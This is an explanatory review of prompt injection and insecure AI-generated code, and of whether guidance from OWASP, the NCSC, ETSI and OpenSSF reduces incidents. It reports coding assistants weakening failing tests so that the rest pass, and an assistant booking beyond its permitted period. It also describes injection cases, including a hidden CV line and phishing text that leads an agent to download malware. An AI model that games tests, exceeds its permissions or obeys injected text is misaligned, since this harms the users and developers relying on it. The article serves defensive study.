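# Prompt injection defences and secure-coding guidance for LLM applications: the evidence that they reduce incidents

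## Prompt injection, insecure generated code and the kinds of evidence

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that continue a piece of text one fragment at a time. Developers now build them into chatbots, email assistants, search tools and software that writes software. One security problem is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. Another is insecure generated code, since the programs a model writes may have flaws that an attacker can exploit. Government agencies, standards bodies and industry groups publish guidance on both problems, meaning recommendations or standards for building and using these systems securely.

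It is hard to tell from incident records how much the guidance helps. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its rankings of software risks, put prompt injection first among the risks of LLM applications for the third year running. The number of recorded incidents was nevertheless relatively low, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This may be because attackers rarely try, because they try and fail, because defences are working, or because successful attacks go unnoticed or are recorded under another name.

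### How an application assembles its input

An LLM application sends the model one block of text, called the context, which usually has several authors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, illustrates this with a financial assistant. The developer has written a system prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful and concise. A user has asked about a company's net income, received an answer, and now asks about its cash flow. The application searches a database for relevant company announcements and adds them to the context, along with the system prompt, the earlier exchange and the new question. The model then continues this text.

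*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes coding tools in which a host program combines the developer's request with source files, bug reports, configuration and error messages. A large project does not fit into the context, so the host retrieves the parts that look relevant. Some tools add notes from earlier sessions, and the output of each test run goes back into the context for the next attempt.

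*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the developer's prompt as *p*, the outside data as *d*, and the model's computation as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where ‖ means that the application joins the two strings end to end. Joining them does not prevent *d* from containing sentences phrased as instructions.

Developers do mark the parts. They wrap them in tags for system, user and tool output, and model companies train models to respect the tags. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should give priority to the higher one. But the marks are themselves part of what the model reads, and it has to learn what they mean. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, locate the difficulty at the first step of processing, where a model turns each word or word fragment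 into a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model a given word gets the same embedding in an instruction as in a document, so the model must infer from context whether to carry the text out or merely process it. When Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent the source of a passage internally, they found that the models went by how the text sounded and not by its label. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), puts it more bluntly: inside the model there is only ever a "next token". (SQL injection, the older database attack in the title, has a dependable fix.)

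Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

*P*(error) = ½ × (1 − TV),

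where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. With TV at 0.98, the best possible guesser is still wrong once in a hundred cases. For raw embeddings some overlap is certain, since words like "the" and "write" occur in instructions and documents alike. For the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in the surrounding context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. Combining this with two further steps, they proved that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that decisions such as calling a tool will stay the same when untrusted text changes its encoding but not its meaning.

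The theorem rules out guaranteed protection, but not defences that make successful attacks rare. It also does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, structurally block attention between them, or let a program outside the model decide whether to permit each action. ASIDE tries to build some separation into the model by rotating the embeddings of data by a fixed angle, so that a word has one representation as an instruction and another as data. Zverev and colleagues reported that the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal), averaged across models, fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injection tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

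Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem and adds that hostile data can do damage even when the model obeys no outside instruction, for example by supplying a false value that the model passes on to a tool. An invoice with the wrong bank account number could do this.

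### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Suppose the developer of the financial assistant restricts it to questions about company accounts, and a user tells it the restriction has lapsed and asks for a limerick about cats. If the assistant writes the limerick, the injection has succeeded but harmed nobody.

Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that the model reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs against a job description. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line instructing the model to approve it, and the model does. The recruiter typed nothing unusual but gets a worse shortlist. NIST notes that the primary user is the victim in many indirect attacks.

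The effect of a prompt injection depends on what the model can access. An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, points out that agents inherit the weaknesses of their underlying model. It gives the example of an email-monitoring agent that downloads malware because of text in a phishing message.

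### Two risks of AI coding assistants

An AI coding assistant is a model or agent that writes or edits software for a developer. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) listed "models generating insecure code" separately from the models' own vulnerability to attack and manipulation. The two are easy to confuse because both put a developer's system at risk.

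Coding assistants can write insecure code without an attacker's involvement. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) summarises an early experiment in which roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions on security-relevant tasks were vulnerable. That rate does not apply to generated code in general, and later studies of programmers working with assistants produced partly conflicting results. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents did the same task in repositories whose neighbouring code was secure, insecure or absent. The new code could be drastically less secure when the neighbouring code was insecure. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists less obvious failures, in which assistants recommend outdated components with known flaws, name packages that do not exist (which an attacker can then register), and delete or weaken failing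 tests so that the remaining ones pass.

The second risk is that someone misleads the assistant through what it reads. OWASP lists bug reports, documentation, error messages, web pages and rules files as ways to do this. Rules files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contain standing instructions. They deserve special care because the assistant rereads them every session, so an outsider who adds a line to one can influence all later work on the project.

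Prompt injection and insecure generated code both become more serious as coding assistants gain autonomy, though in different ways. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete, where a person accepts each suggestion, to agents that start tasks on their own. They single out level 3, where the assistant begins to run commands and a flaw can affect the developer's machine, and level 4, where a person reviews only the finished result and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone looks. A security check on finished code may catch a vulnerable function whatever caused it, but it cannot reverse a command that a misled agent has already run. Confining the agent to an isolated environment limits what such a command can affect, but does not make the function secure. The two risks can also occur together, since a tampered rules file may lead an assistant to write vulnerable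 code. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) examines this possibility.

### Attempts, vulnerabilities, test results and incidents

The CV example shows how much the kinds of evidence differ. A candidate who submits a CV with the hidden line has made an attempt, even if no model ever reads it. If the recruiting tool lets such a line change a score, the tool has a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could exploit, even if nobody has. A researcher who gets a doctored CV approved in a test copy of the tool has carried out a successful test attack. An incident is an attack on a real system, or a failure of one, that has an unwanted result outside a test, such as an employer interviewing the wrong person. For code there is a still weaker category, the scanner finding, which is a possible weakness that an automated tool reports and nobody has yet confirmed to be exploitable.

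*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) counts attempted injections and separately tests whether models comply with them, but it does not count incidents. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further sources for phrases typical of injections and found 31,206 matches. Of these, 15,387, slightly under half, turned out to be instructions to a machine; benign matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The compliance experiment ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% where the page's structure remained visible.

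Other sources use the word "incident" less carefully. According to Respan, a software vendor, OWASP's 2026 ranking drew on 7,714 "real incidents" from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. An entry in a vulnerability database documents a flaw that may not have led to any event, so the label covers at least two kinds of evidence. Real incidents can also have causes other than prompt injection. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The article mentions no attacker, so a tally of prompt injection incidents should leave this case out.

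### From published guidance to less harm

Evidence has to cover five links to show that guidance reduces incidents. OWASP's advice that a person should explicitly approve every change to a rules file can serve as an example.

1. **Guidance is published.** The document establishes what OWASP recommends.
2. **Developers follow it.** Teams switch the approval step on, and the reviewers actually read what they approve. Repository settings would reveal the first and not the second.
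3. **The control works in tests.** Testers plant harmful changes and count how many get through. NIST cautions that evaluations may understate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do, and a control that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail against adaptive ones, which testers adjust to the defence in front of them.
4. **Attacks in the world fail.** Real attempts succeed less often against teams with the control than against comparable teams without it.
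5. **Harm falls.** Attackers do not simply move to bug reports or web pages and do the same damage from there.

Any of these can be true while the next one is false. A control may do very well in tests but go unused, or teams may adopt it everywhere and attackers may still bypass it.

### What a count of incidents measures

The last two links are the ones for which people most want to use incident counts. Such a count is the product of four quantities:

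*recorded incidents = attempts × chance of success × chance of harm given success × share detected, reported and correctly classified*

This is an identity because the intermediate terms cancel. The chance of success is successes divided by attempts, the chance of harm is harmful successes divided by successes, and the last factor is recorded incidents divided by harmful successes. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the factors interact.

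| Invented scenario | Attempts | Chance of success | Chance of harm | Share recorded | Harmful events | Recorded incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting year | 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 25% | 200 | 50 |
| Attempts double, control halves success | 200,000 | 1% | 10% | 25% | 200 | 50 |
| Attempts double, no control | 200,000 | 2% | 10% | 25% | 400 | 100 |
| No control, reporting falls | 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 200 | 20 |

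In the second scenario the control works as intended but the count stays at 50, so a comparison with the starting year would wrongly suggest that the control had achieved nothing. The right comparison is with the third scenario, in which attempts rise by the same amount without the control and harmful events reach 400, but in practice nobody observes that year. The last scenario has the opposite problem, because recorded incidents fall by 60% while the number of people harmed stays the same.

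The final factor can make the recorded number too high as well as too low. If a database also includes events that were not prompt injection, or flaws that led to no event, the recorded number may exceed the true one, and the factor is then no longer a share. Classification is harder for insecure generated code, because the attempts are attacks on the finished software and classifying them correctly requires knowing that a model wrote the faulty lines. A report on a break-in may describe the flaw in detail without recording who or what wrote it.

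Researchers also cannot simply use a laboratory attack success rate as the chance that a real attack succeeds, because the attacks and systems that testers choose may differ from those that attackers choose. To attribute a fall in incidents to a control, researchers therefore need either separate estimates of attempts and reporting, or a comparison group that faced similar attacks and recorded them in the same way.

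## What the guidance asks developers to do

Most of the current advice comes from five documents. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026, for developers, software architects and security teams. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications dates from December 2025. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a review by the security vendor Invicti, the LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. David C's article for the NCSC also appeared in December 2025, as did the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) released a detailed guide for coding assistants in August 2025.

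OWASP, the NCSC and ETSI all expect some risk to remain after a developer follows their advice. David C gives the fullest argument for this, which affects how much a developer can expect from each control.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have long dealt with a problem that looks like prompt injection. A website that finds customers by name may build a database command, written in the language SQL, by joining its own text to whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who enters SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it. The dependable remedy is the parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with a gap in it, and the database parses the command before filling the gap with the visitor's text as a plain value, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

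Parameterised queries work because a database treats commands and values differently. Developers can't rely on that distinction in a language model, which, as David C pointed out, only predicts the next token. According to Respan, OWASP also found no clean equivalent to a parameterised query in its 2026 entry on prompt injection.

David C therefore compares prompt injection instead to an older type of flaw called the confused deputy. The deputy is a program with powers that its callers lack. For instance, a billing program might be allowed to write to an accounts file that ordinary users cannot change, and an attacker could misuse that permission by tricking the program into writing there. In ordinary software, the developer can fix this, for example by making the program check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because no such fix exists for them, and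 concludes that developers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

For design, this means assuming that anyone who can add text to the model's input can also use its tools. David C says the worst case of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An assistant that can only summarise web pages might give its user a misleading summary. If the same assistant can also pay invoices, the worst case is a payment to the attacker. David C writes that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The article doesn't list uses to avoid or set a threshold for tolerable risk, so each organisation has to decide for itself.

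The argument is more convincing about whether defences can guarantee safety than about how often they fail. The theorem by Pant and colleagues supports it for defences that work only inside the model's shared pipeline. But David C does not estimate how often a well-defended application would fail, and the case for abandoning a project depends partly on that rate and on how many times an attacker can try. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who sends a thousand emails can expect about one success.

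The history of SQL injection also shows that developers can be slow to adopt even a dependable remedy, and prompt injection has no such remedy. David C dates the peak of SQL injection attacks to around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of them were protected. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins.

ETSI addresses the same difficulty through procedural requirements. Anyone deciding whether to create an AI system has to document the need for it, the security risks and the planned mitigations. Developers who find a threat they cannot resolve have to tell the organisation that runs the system, which has to tell its users. ETSI also warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk despite the controls. Unlike David C, it does not suggest that some systems should avoid using an LLM altogether.

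### Instructions to the model and filters

The easiest control is to tell the model how to behave. The developer writes in the system prompt that the model should treat documents as material to work on and not obey them, then marks where each document begins and ends. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking data sections made injection harder, and adds that even simple tags around outside content can help. The article presents these measures as ways to make attacks harder and does not suggest that they can stop them.

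OWASP is stricter about what a system prompt should not do. Its 2026 list has an entry on "hidden context", meaning everything the application shows the model but not the user, such as the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders can discover all of it. Putting a password in the prompt therefore effectively publishes it. Similarly, a prompt instruction that only managers may see salaries should not be the only protection. The application should check the user's role itself and leave salaries out of the context for anyone who is not a manager.

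An auditor can check that these instructions exist by asking to see the system prompt, and can find out when they were added if the developer keeps a log of changes to it, as ETSI recommends. Finding out whether the model follows them under attack requires testing.

Filters examine text on its way into or out of the model. An input filter may look for phrases that often occur in attacks. David C is wary of such filters because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack, and advises caution towards any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. A filter that checks only text would also miss instructions hidden in an image. *OWASP LLM01*, the 2025 version of OWASP's prompt injection entry, describes an attack of this kind, in which the image accompanies harmless text, and calls for more research on defences.

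Some output filters judge the quality of an answer. SC Media's account of OWASP's 2025 advice lists three checks, which test whether the answer is based on the right data, relevant to the question, and coherent. These checks can catch answers that stray from the task. They are less useful when the data itself is malicious, since an answer that accurately repeats a false bank account number from a doctored invoice could pass all three.

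Other output controls work without judging what the output means. OWASP asks developers to treat the model's output as untrusted before passing it to a browser, a database or a command line. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition also covers terminal windows that act on control codes in the text they display, and chat windows that automatically load an outside image or other resource mentioned in an answer. Loading the resource can send private data to whoever owns the address. The application can prevent this by showing the address as plain text.

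An outside tester can check the chat window by getting the application to display a harmless address and watching whether the window contacts it. One trial nearly settles the question. Testing an input filter is less conclusive, because even if it blocks a thousand attacks, a different one might get through.

### Permissions, approval and isolation

Most guidance on prompt injection concerns what happens after an attack succeeds. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, OWASP's preferred approach is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict in advance what the model may do and where its output may go.

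Least privilege, giving a system only the access its task requires, is the main way to do this. OWASP's entry on "excessive agency" separates three faults: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Respan gives an example of each. An email extension that only needs to read a mailbox can also send messages. A connection meant for reading a database logs in with an account that can change and delete records. An application carries out a high-impact action without asking anyone to confirm it. The first two are simple to fix by removing the sending function and using a read-only account.

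When an application does need a risky function, OWASP recommends deciding outside the model whether to use it. Ordinary program code holds the credentials, and a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules, checks each sensitive request at the time of execution. Suppose a customer service assistant asks to refund £500. The policy engine checks that the order exists, that it belongs to the logged-in customer, and that the amount is within the limit. It ignores the model's reasons for the request, so a persuasive email can't influence the check. An attacker could still obtain a refund that satisfies every rule, so developers need to write the rules as carefully as the prompt.

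David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email would lose access to any tool that the stranger could not use. This is fairly restrictive, because people want an email agent to act on messages, for example by accepting an invitation or filing a receipt. Memory complicates the rule further, because an injection written to an agent's stored notes can affect later sessions, as OWASP's 2026 entry points out. The stranger's influence may therefore continue after the agent has read the email.

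For agents, OWASP extends least privilege to "least agency". Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, another vendor's summary, explains this as granting only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task needs. For example, an agent that has permission to send email might still have to leave each message as a draft until its user presses send.

Permissions are among the easiest controls for an outsider to check. An auditor can list the agent's tools and accounts, log in with the same credentials and try something the agent should not be able to do, such as deleting a database record. The result does not depend on how the model responds to a particular prompt. People can still disagree about whether the application needs each permission it has.

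Human approval is harder to assess. SC Media reports that OWASP's 2025 advice calls for a person to approve high-risk actions. ETSI recommends that designers build systems that allow human oversight and make outputs easy for people to judge. If a developer relies on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires them to design, verify and maintain technical measures that support it.

An outsider can trigger a risky action in a test account to check whether the application waits for approval, but cannot check whether employees read the requests before approving them. The approval log may offer a hint, for example if one person approved two hundred requests in five minutes. Employees who do read the requests can still be deceived if the model writes the descriptions, because a misled model may describe a payment to an attacker as a routine invoice. An approval screen is safer if it takes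 the amount and recipient directly from the pending transaction.

Isolation means running the model's tools in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files, networks and other systems. OWASP recommends sandboxes to limit an application's access to internal services and an attacker's ability to send data out. ETSI requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, largely to contain non-public training data, but has no equivalent provision for running agents. A tester can check a sandbox by trying to open a forbidden file or contact an unapproved address from inside it. As with permissions, the test does not depend on how the model behaves.

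### Logging and testing

David C advises developers to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. The reasoning is that attackers will probably need several attempts to get an attack right, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack while the attacker is still working on it. This assumes that attackers practise on the live system rather than on their own copy.

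Full logs help to investigate leaks, but they may also cause them, because they contain whatever users and their correspondents wrote. Respan notes that OWASP counts logs among the channels through which an application can disclose confidential information. Logs therefore need their own access controls.

OWASP also calls for agents that are "inspectable, traceable and instrumentable" in its Agent Control Standard, which its *Resources Library* lists as a recent publication. "Instrumentable" means that others can attach measuring tools to the agents. With some cooperation from the company, an outsider can check logging by doing something recognisable in the application, noting the time, and asking to see the record.

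ETSI marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Its provisions on the controls most relevant to prompt injection divide as follows.

| Control | ETSI requires | ETSI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Grant only what the system's function needs, and assess the risk | |
| Human oversight | Build and verify technical measures where oversight serves as a risk control | Include the capability for oversight in the design |
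| Prompts | Keep an audit trail that covers the prompts built into the system | Log changes to system prompts |
| Logging | Record system and user actions | Analyse the records for anomalies and breaches |
| Testing before use | Assess security before release, and test again before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Testing after changes | | Treat a major update as a new version and test it afresh |

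Because of this division, an organisation can meet the logging requirement by recording everything, even if it never looks at the records. It can meet the testing requirement by testing its own product, although an outside tester would have less reason to be lenient. An auditor can confirm that a security assessment took place and read its findings, but the ETSI standard does not specify what share of attacks a system may let through.

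ETSI also does not tell testers to try prompt injection in particular. The standard's introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but the examples in its provision on threat analysis are data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and two attacks that extract information about that data. A more general provision requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines broadly enough to include prompt injection. A team that worked only from the examples might not realise that prompt injection is covered.

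OWASP gives more specific guidance on how to test. Respan describes OWASP's Top 10 as a list of what to look for, with a separate AI Testing Guide and GenAI Red Teaming Guide to explain how to look. Respan sells red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to make a system fail, so it has an interest in recommending it. But it also suggests a step that costs nothing, which is to label untested risks as untested in the report so that readers do not take them for passes. Testing for some risks requires access to the company's software supply chain and data, so a tester who can only chat with the application cannot cover them.

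### Written instructions for coding assistants

Guidance on coding assistants relies much more on instructing the model. OpenSSF's guide explains how to write a rules file that makes an assistant produce safer code, and includes a long sample paragraph for developers to adapt. The guide is based on expert opinion and recommendations in the literature, and OpenSSF invites readers to experiment.

Much of the sample is familiar secure-programming advice, now addressed to the assistant. The assistant should check the format and length of user input, use parameterised queries, and escape special characters before a web page displays what a user wrote. It should keep passwords and access keys out of the code. The code should log errors without revealing internal details to the user. The assistant should also write tests for functions that matter to security, including negative tests that confirm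 the program fails safely when given input it should reject.

Other parts apply to particular platforms and languages. Containers, which package a program with what it needs to run, should not run with full administrator rights. Python code should not execute what a user typed, and Rust code should avoid blocks that switch off the language's memory checks unless the author documents a reason. In C, the sample recommends functions that limit how much they copy, such as `strncpy`. That function can prevent a program from writing past the end of a buffer, but it can also leave text without its end marker, which causes errors later, so code that follows the guidance may still need review.

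OpenSSF wants developers to use only the relevant parts of the sample instructions. Instructions should be concise, specific and actionable. Irrelevant ones can do harm, because the assistant may add unnecessary or even incorrect code to guard against attacks that cannot happen in that project. For example, a small command-line tool does not need rules about web page headers. Choosing the relevant parts takes some knowledge of security, which makes it difficult for the developers who most need the help.

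The rules on dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on, are partly a response to assistants sometimes recommending packages that do not exist. OpenSSF cites an experiment by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues in which 19.7% of the models' 2.23 million package recommendations were for nonexistent packages. In its sample instructions, OpenSSF therefore tells the assistant to prefer popular, trusted libraries, install them through the language's official package manager, state version numbers, and avoid adding packages that may be malicious or invented. OpenSSF also asks for a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that helps its owners respond when one turns out to have a flaw.

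A model cannot follow all of these rules from memory. It cannot reliably tell which packages exist, and it may not have seen the latest stable version of a package, because new versions appear after its training ends. The rules about checking that packages exist and preferring the latest stable version make more sense for an assistant that can look up the official package registry. A program that compares every new dependency with the registry could do some of this checking without relying on the assistant.

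Once the assistant has written the code, OpenSSF suggests reviewing it with two follow-up requests. The developer first asks the assistant to find problems in its previous answer, then asks it to improve the answer in light of those problems. If the developer suspects a particular weakness, a narrower request is better. It names the part of the code and the kind of vulnerability, supplies relevant facts about the program, and asks the assistant to justify its conclusion with specific evidence, because a developer can't check a bare assurance that the code is secure.

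OpenSSF's sample includes one weaker form of review, in which the assistant is told to "run or simulate" security scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep and revise the code until it passes all the simulated scans. A model that simulates a scanner predicts what the report might look like instead of applying the scanner's rules to the actual code, so it may predict a clean result for flawed code. Elsewhere in the sample, OpenSSF asks for real scans in the project's automated build process, which leave reports that an outsider can verify.

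OpenSSF also advises developers not to tell the assistant to act as a security expert, but to state what the code has to do, such as check the length of an input. Some experiments found that expert personas helped little or made results worse, though OpenSSF may revise this advice as more evidence arrives.

OWASP puts little trust in instructions to a model, while OpenSSF's guide consists mostly of such instructions. The two address different situations. When an assistant writes careless code, nobody is working against the instruction, so a reminder to use parameterised queries may be enough. People and scanners can also examine the code before it runs. Once a hostile bug report enters the context, the rules file protects no better than any other system prompt. Attackers can also target the file itself, which is why OWASP's cheat sheet recommends that a person approve every change.

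Anyone can check whether an open-source project has a rules file, but the only evidence that the assistant followed it is the code. Good code may equally come from the model's training or from a programmer who fixed the assistant's mistakes.

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, emphasise people more. OpenSSF draws repeatedly on their 2024 paper on AI coding assistants, which calls the tools "no substitute for experienced developers". The agencies want developers to review and understand generated code, and suggest that teams discuss the code and its prompts in reviews open to the whole company. They would prohibit uncontrolled access to cloud-based assistants for business software development, partly because descriptions of a company's infrastructure can be sensitive. Automated scanners, or chatbots that criticise the code, can reduce the risk further.

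The guidance also suggests labelling AI-generated code and recording which tool produced it. The labels help testers and outside auditors find this code, although they don't immediately make it safer. They would also make it easier to tell, after a break-in is discovered, whether a model wrote the faulty lines.

NIST's secure development practices for generative AI extend its general framework for secure software to organisations that build models and AI systems, so they resemble ETSI's standard more than a rules file.

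### Agreement, differences and legal force

The documents agree on the main priorities for prompt injection. OWASP and David C both put limiting the model's actions ahead of trying to recognise hostile text, and ETSI requires limited permissions. But the documents draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each organisation had reached these ideas independently. ETSI cites OWASP and earlier NCSC guidelines. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to those guidelines and to a UK government code of practice, and David C arranges the NCSC advice to match ETSI's earlier specification. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps its risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

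The documents differ in how specific they are. ETSI covers an AI system from design to disposal and assigns duties to developers, operators and the people who control data, but leaves most technical choices open. OWASP describes particular faults and remedies. OpenSSF supplies wording that a programmer can use immediately. A company could follow one document closely and still omit a measure that is basic in another, such as a sandbox for a running agent.

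The guidance from OWASP, David C, OpenSSF and the UK Government is not legally binding, although Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary and allows organisations to meet the code's provisions in ways the guide does not list.

To claim conformity with the ETSI standard, an organisation has to satisfy its "shall" provisions, and a companion ETSI document explains how to assess this. The standard also set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for national adoption and the withdrawal of conflicting national standards, but this applies to standards bodies, not software companies. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no underlying directive or regulation.

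A contract can still make the standard binding on a particular supplier. ETSI requires organisations to investigate any outside provider they use, and recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard too. A bank that adopts the standard might therefore require a small chatbot company to follow it, and would then have a reason to ask for the test reports.

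## How the guidance is written and revised

Companies that follow the OWASP list give most attention to the risks at the top, so it matters how OWASP decides the order. Lambros and Wilson (2026) give the fullest account in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros co-leads the list and Steve Wilson founded it. Their paper, which is not an official OWASP publication, explains how the 2026 edition combined a vote by security practitioners with records of vulnerabilities and harm.

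### Three editions of the OWASP list

OWASP released version 0.5 of the list in May 2023 and version 1.1 that October, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024. Votes alone determined the order in both editions. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security vendor, that the risks on the first list had been purely theoretical, and that 2026 was the first time the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

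The table traces each 2026 entry back through the earlier editions, using Respan's mapping. The last two columns come from Lambros and Wilson.

| Risk, under its 2026 name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of 2026 position | 2026 tier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Vote and data | Top pair |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | Vote and data | Top pair |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Vote and data | Middle |
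| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Vote and data | Middle |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Vote only | Middle |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Vote only | Lower |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Vote and data | Lower |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 | Vote and data | Lower |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | Vote only | Lower |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Vote and data | Lower |

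Unbounded consumption means requests that overload a service or run up its costs. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in search systems that find passages similar to a query. Two entries from 2023 have no row of their own because OWASP merged model theft into unbounded consumption and split insecure plugin design between excessive agency and supply chain. Respan points out that the renumbering can cause mistakes. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption now, so a test report that gives the number without the year is ambiguous.

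Lambros and Wilson found that their method could not reliably rank the risks within each tier. Excessive agency is the only entry they describe as having clearly moved. Infosecurity Magazine called misinformation a "significant mover" for its rise from ninth to seventh, but it is still in the lower tier, where Lambros and Wilson decline to defend any order among the last four entries. The project placed unbounded consumption by vote alone, so its four-place rise does not reflect the data.

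### Candidates and voters

The working group started the 2026 edition with 20 candidates. Ten were the 2025 entries, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the group folded into existing entries. About 29 practitioners scored the candidates for importance, and the project calculated a median rank for each.

OWASP credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with developing the edition, while 29 people voted on the ranking. Both figures can be right, since people can write or review text without voting. But Invicti was misleading when it explained the vote's heavy weight by citing the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. If a few of the 29 had changed their votes, a closely placed risk could have moved up or down. Lambros and Wilson do not describe how the project chose the voters.

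The working group also departed from the vote when it chose which risks to list. Voters ranked persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent stores between sessions, fourth of the 20. They ranked attacks through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, seventh. Neither has its own entry, though the prompt injection entry now covers some attacks on memory. According to Respan, OWASP's reasons were that thin new categories would have splintered the list and that risks specific to agents belong in the separate agentic list. These decisions are reasonable, but a reader who knows only that the vote counted for three-quarters would not expect the fourth-ranked risk to lack its own entry.

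Insecure code from AI assistants was one of the risks the group merged into a broader entry. According to Respan, it now falls under improper output handling, which is ranked tenth. A company that reads only the headings could easily miss the risk.

### Combining the vote with the data

The vote received 75% of the weight and the data 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders reasoned that the list is a product of consensus and that a single noisy year of data should not override practitioners' collective judgement. They intended the data's share to be enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the data differed widely.

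The weights alone do not determine the order. Prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth in the data. If OWASP had simply averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have scored

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75,

and any risk ranked second on both would have beaten it with a score of 2. Lambros and Wilson tried a blend of ranks, and sensitive information disclosure did come first.

Their main method uses the size of the differences as well as the order. It converts each risk's vote and its estimated incident rate into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average, and then calculates

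*score* = 0.75 × *z*(vote) + 0.25 × *z*(data).

Unlike z-scores, ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between risks. If the risks in fifth to twelfth place have almost the same incident rate, a risk can fall from fifth to twelfth with very little change in its z-score.

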